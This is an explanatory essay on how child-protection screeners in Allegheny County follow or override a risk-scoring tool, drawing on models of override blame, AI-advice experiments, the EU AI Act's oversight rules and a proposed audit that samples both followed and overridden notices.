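An analytics team in the Allegheny department held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode high-risk notices. Workers didn't know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but in some months they felt they had exceeded an unstated limit. One supervisor believed that "someone's watching" to make sure staff sent most high-risk reports for investigation.

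Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff were formally free to override the tool. Yet one supervisor said that screeners who saw a high-risk notice on a report with no safety concerns would ask whether they had to send it on, and added that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

Following a high-risk notice is less work than overriding it, because only staff who override must write an explanation. The tool's designers wanted this step to make people reflect, but staff found it tedious, and some may have let notices stand to avoid it. The explanations were also supposed to alert the department to mistaken scores, but workers usually heard nothing back, and the replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. Some stopped giving feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool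 less often than before.

Caseworkers pushed in the other direction, toward screening reports out. They investigate without seeing the score, and some complained to a supervisor about visits that the supervisor had approved only because of pressure to follow a notice. During the observations, the same supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 to avoid burdening caseworkers. An agency has to ration caseworkers' time, but their workload is not evidence of whether a particular child is safe.

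These accounts come from 13 people describing how the office felt to them. The pressure can't have been overwhelming, since supervisors were still regularly overriding the defaults in 2024. Managers had good reason to review overrides, because some were surely mistakes. But they reviewed only overrides, so they could not catch mistakes that workers made by following a wrong notice.

### When only overriding has a price

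A supervisor who weighs the evidence perfectly will still follow the tool too often if overriding it brings extra blame. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who feels worse about an error after going against a recommendation than about the same error without one. Applied to a hotline, their rule for when to investigate after a high-risk notice is:

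risk above which the supervisor investigates = N / (N + M + B)

N is the harm of a needless investigation, M is the harm of a missed case, and B is the extra blame for missing a case after overriding a notice. If N is 1, M is 9 and B is 0, the threshold is 10%, as in the earlier examples. If B rises to 10, so that a miss after an override feels about twice as bad, the threshold falls to 5%.

Suppose an office receives high-risk notices on 100 reports. Based on both the score and the call, 20 of the reports carry a 3% risk, 20 carry a 7% risk and 60 carry a 30% risk. Without extra blame, the supervisor closes the 40 reports below 10%. With extra blame, the supervisor closes only the 20 at 3% and sends investigators to the 20 at 7%. Those visits reach 1.4 endangered children on average and needlessly disturb 18.6 families. Even if a missed case counts as nine times as bad as a needless visit,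 the visits do more harm than good (18.6 against 12.6). The override rate still drops from 40% to 20%, which would look like progress to managers who review only that rate.

Paperwork has a slightly different effect, because the supervisor has to write the explanation whether or not the override turns out to be right. If the supervisor minds writing it 30% as much as causing a needless investigation, the threshold falls from 10% to 7%. If the supervisor minds writing it more than causing a needless investigation, they will follow the notice even when certain that the child is safe.

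Neither burden depends on how good the tool is. An explanation form would have discouraged caseworkers in Illinois from dismissing the absurd 90% ratings, just as it discourages Allegheny's staff from dismissing better ones. Making overrides harder may still be worthwhile where people override too freely, as most of the bail judges did. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that added burdens can improve decisions when a person's priorities differ from the organisation's. But a form stops the overrides that staff can't be bothered to defend, which may include some good ones when staff are busy.

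The blame is also uneven. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, or how well a rejected applicant would have worked. People therefore seldom get blamed for being too cautious. At a hotline, staff have more to fear from overriding a high-risk notice than a low-risk one. This probably leads them to visit too many high-scoring families and has little effect on how they treat low-scoring ones.

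### Overriding to look skilled

In other workplaces, people may override a tool to show that they are worth employing. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who makes forecasts with an algorithm's help. The manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's forecast and the outcome, and uses them to judge the worker's skill.

Suppose half of the workers are right 90% of the time on their own and the other half 60%, while the algorithm is right 75% of the time. The firm would do best if the weaker workers always followed the algorithm and the stronger ones always trusted themselves. But then only strong workers would override the algorithm, so weak workers sometimes override it too in order to pass for strong ones. If the workers' errors are unrelated to the algorithm's, then in the model, weak workers override it in about two-thirds of their disagreements with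 it. This lowers their accuracy to about 65%, from the 75% they would get by always following it.

The weak workers in this model know the algorithm is better and override it anyway. No one in the model is biased or confused, so training these workers to understand the tool wouldn't help. Weitzner cites a 2013 study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations, which suggests the worry about appearances is realistic. The model fits a hotline less well, because managers there rarely learn whether an override was right.

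People may follow AI recommendations less when they are concerned about how their use of AI looks to others, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people classified 50 blurred images. After each answer, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half had been told that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. This group switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often and was 2.7 points less accurate.

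The prospect of a review made Almog's participants follow the AI less, while Allegheny's reviews apparently made staff follow the tool more, probably because the two groups had different ideas of what the reviewer wanted. Allegheny's staff knew that the review meetings were about overrides. Almog's participants heard a neutral description of the review and seem to have assumed that relying on the AI would look bad. Almog suggests that encouragement from managers in Larimer County may have removed some of that stigma.

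Rewarding accuracy avoids favouring either answer in advance. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who were paid for accuracy sought less advice from an AI, overrode it more often and gave more correct answers. But the advice was usually wrong, so the experiments don't show that the same reward would make people follow good advice.

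### Saying nothing in close cases

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that a tool should sometimes withhold its recommendation. In a simplified version of one of their examples, the records and the call each suggest a level of risk, and the true risk is the average of the two. A missed case and a needless investigation are equally bad, so the screener should investigate when the risk is above 50%. The tool recommends an investigation whenever the records alone suggest a risk above 50%. Missing a case after the tool has recommended an investigation feels twice as bad to the screener as missing one without that recommendation, so the recommendation lowers the screener's threshold to one-third.

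One family's risk appears to be 55% based on the records and 30% based on the call. The true risk is 42.5%, so the screener should close the report, but the recommendation leads them to investigate. In 100 such cases, on average, 57.5 visits are needless and 42.5 find a child in danger, a net loss of 15.

Now suppose the tool shows nothing when the records suggest a risk between 45% and 55%. The screener knows only that the records point to about 50%, estimates the risk at 40% and closes the report. Withholding the figure loses some information. If the call had suggested 47%, the true risk would have been 51%, and the screener would have estimated 48.5% and wrongly closed the report. But the decision was nearly a toss-up, so the net loss over 100 such cases is only two. If the records suggested 90%, withholding the figure would lose too much information to be worthwhile.

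The same reasoning implies that an agency whose staff are afraid to override high-risk notices should issue fewer of them. When staff face heavy blame and the tool has much less information than they do, giving any recommendation can be worse than giving none.

Allegheny already does something similar by showing notices only for high and low scores and a bare number in between. But screeners can still treat the number as a recommendation. The screener who said "I have to recommend it" was looking at a score below the mandatory screen-in level. The model also assumes that people understand what it means when the tool gives no advice and feel no extra blame in those cases. An agency would have to check both assumptions.

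*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) later tested several kinds of advice in an experiment with 1,083 people. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. They saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Either the role or the personality type alone was enough to get 76% of the decisions right.

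| Advice | Correct decisions | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| The algorithm's best prediction for each type | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The same, but withheld for two types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best prediction for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The same, but withheld for two types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The most successful advice came from an algorithm that left engineers out of its calculations, because participants could see for themselves that every engineer was good. For example, the standard algorithm recommended hiring type E applicants because at least half of them, counting engineers, were good. Fewer than half of the type E applicants in sales and communications were good, so the redesigned algorithm recommended rejecting type E applicants. Participants could still hire the type E engineers. They overrode this advice more often than the standard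 advice but made better decisions, so a rise in overrides can be a sign that a tool has improved.

The experiment doesn't test the theory about blame, since nobody blamed the participants. Withholding advice may have helped simply because participants could infer from the silence that the applicant was one of two types. The designers also knew exactly what participants could see, whereas a hotline would first have to learn which reports its staff can judge well from the call alone. Douglas County's practice of deciding before looking at the score would provide some of that information.

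Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make personal-finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it at random. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when they got it only sometimes, apparently because weighing it against their own judgement every time was a burden. People who didn't consider themselves experts tended to accept less. By analogy, withholding some scores might make veteran screeners more receptive to the scores they do see, and new staff less receptive. But the advice in the experiment was always sound, while screening scores are imperfect, so accepting more of them isn't always an improvement.

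### Telling staff how the tool works

In the demand-forecasting experiment, telling people which variables went into the algorithm cut their errors by a quarter. Allegheny kept such details from its staff because it worried that they would game the score.

That worry has some basis, since one worker admitted to leaving out allegation types to keep a score from rising unfairly. The override rules give screeners another reason to do this. A screener who expects a report to score 18 could leave out an allegation, get a 17 and avoid justifying an override. This would be worse than an open override because it would leave a false record for the next person who looks up the family.

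Hiding how a score works from staff is a weak defence against manipulation, and in Allegheny County it probably hindered honest workers more than it stopped dishonest ones. The county's Department of Human Services published the second version's weighted variables in an appendix to its 2019 methodology report, where screeners could find them. Some screeners learned how the tool worked by rerunning the score with small changes. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that the secrecy achieved its purpose, and they found that it left staff distrustful and poorly equipped to use the tool.

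An agency could explain all of the AFST's inputs to staff without giving the exact weights. Knowing that the tool doesn't use information about whether a father ever sees his child, for example, helps a screener interpret the score but gives them no way to manipulate it. Most of the inputs come automatically from county databases, and workers can't change much of that data without making their own case records less accurate. They have discretion mainly over the allegation types and, to some extent, the people they list on a report. The agency could also log every time someone runs a score and compare the entries in a sample of reports with notes of the calls.

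### Human oversight in law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design each such system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stop it if necessary. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, and to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case.

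Article 14 doesn't mention underreliance. Its requirements about understanding a system and interpreting its output could help prevent that error too, but it explicitly warns only about overreliance. One argument for this imbalance is that a person whose case officials decide without using the tool is no worse off than before the tool existed, while overreliance exposes them to a new kind of mistake. But underreliance can still leave a child in danger when a screener dismisses a high score. A general warning about automation bias also doesn't help anyone tell good recommendations from bad ones.

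These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list also covers some systems used by police, courts and public-benefit offices, but doesn't name child-protection hotlines. The Act doesn't govern Allegheny's use of its tool.

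Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), surveyed 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because having a human involved makes a flawed algorithm seem safe and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it does. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

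Much of the later evidence supports Green. Most bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode their tool, and many radiologists accepted wrong suggestions. In Allegheny, formal authority also differs from practice. The county can point to its supervisors' power to override the tool, but the supervisors worry about using it too often.

A defender of oversight can reply that people at a hotline check the tool for errors and also supply information from the call, which the tool doesn't have. Emergency doctors knew things their score left out, and in Larimer County staff with a score appear to have protected children better than staff without one. Green's criticism is therefore strongest where the person sees little that the tool hasn't already used, as in the bail court. The Larimer trial is also close to the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight,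 which suggests the demand is reasonable.

### Auditing both kinds of error

An agency that reviews only overrides will find underreliance and miss overreliance. To find both, it has to randomly sample the recommendations staff followed as well as those they overrode.

Suppose a county issues 1,000 high-risk notices in a year. Staff follow 700 and override 300, and reviewers examine 100 of each.

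| Staff decision | Notices | Wrong decisions in a sample of 100 | Estimated wrong decisions in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the notice | 700 | 20 | 140 (overreliance) |
| Overrode the notice | 300 | 15 | 45 (underreliance) |

A review of overrides alone would find only the 45 cases of underreliance and might lead managers to discourage overriding, although following wrong notices is the bigger problem. Samples of this size are large enough to show that, since the 95% confidence intervals (about 93 to 202 for overreliance and 28 to 70 for underreliance) don't overlap. The county should take separate samples for low-risk notices, where the two errors have the opposite consequences for families.

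Reviewers need to know what staff knew at the time. Whether staff follow the tool's recommendation or override it, they should record their main reason in a line or two and note whether anyone had confirmed the facts behind it. If the form is the same length either way, following no longer saves them work. They should record the reason immediately, so that they can't improve it once they know how the case turned out. Ideally, they would also write down a provisional decision before seeing the score.

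At least two reviewers should then judge each decision from those notes and the records available that day, without knowing what happened to the family. They will sometimes disagree, but frequent disagreement would be a sign that the error counts are rough. Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the staff, such as misunderstanding a custom that neither group recognises.

As a separate check, the county can compare what happened to children after staff followed and overrode the notices, among cases with similar scores and recorded reasons. Hospital visits for injuries would be a better measure than removals, but the comparison can still mislead because staff choose which notices to override. If the law allows it, the county could choose at random which families to visit among cases that reviewers consider evenly balanced, which would give it two comparable groups.

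Kawakami and colleagues recommend giving workers balanced feedback on the strengths and shortcomings of their decisions, and involving workers in designing the measures of a good decision. The audit could supply that feedback. At a monthly meeting, staff could then discuss which reasons for following or overriding the tool had proved sound, and pass repeated complaints about the same kind of score to the people who maintain the model.
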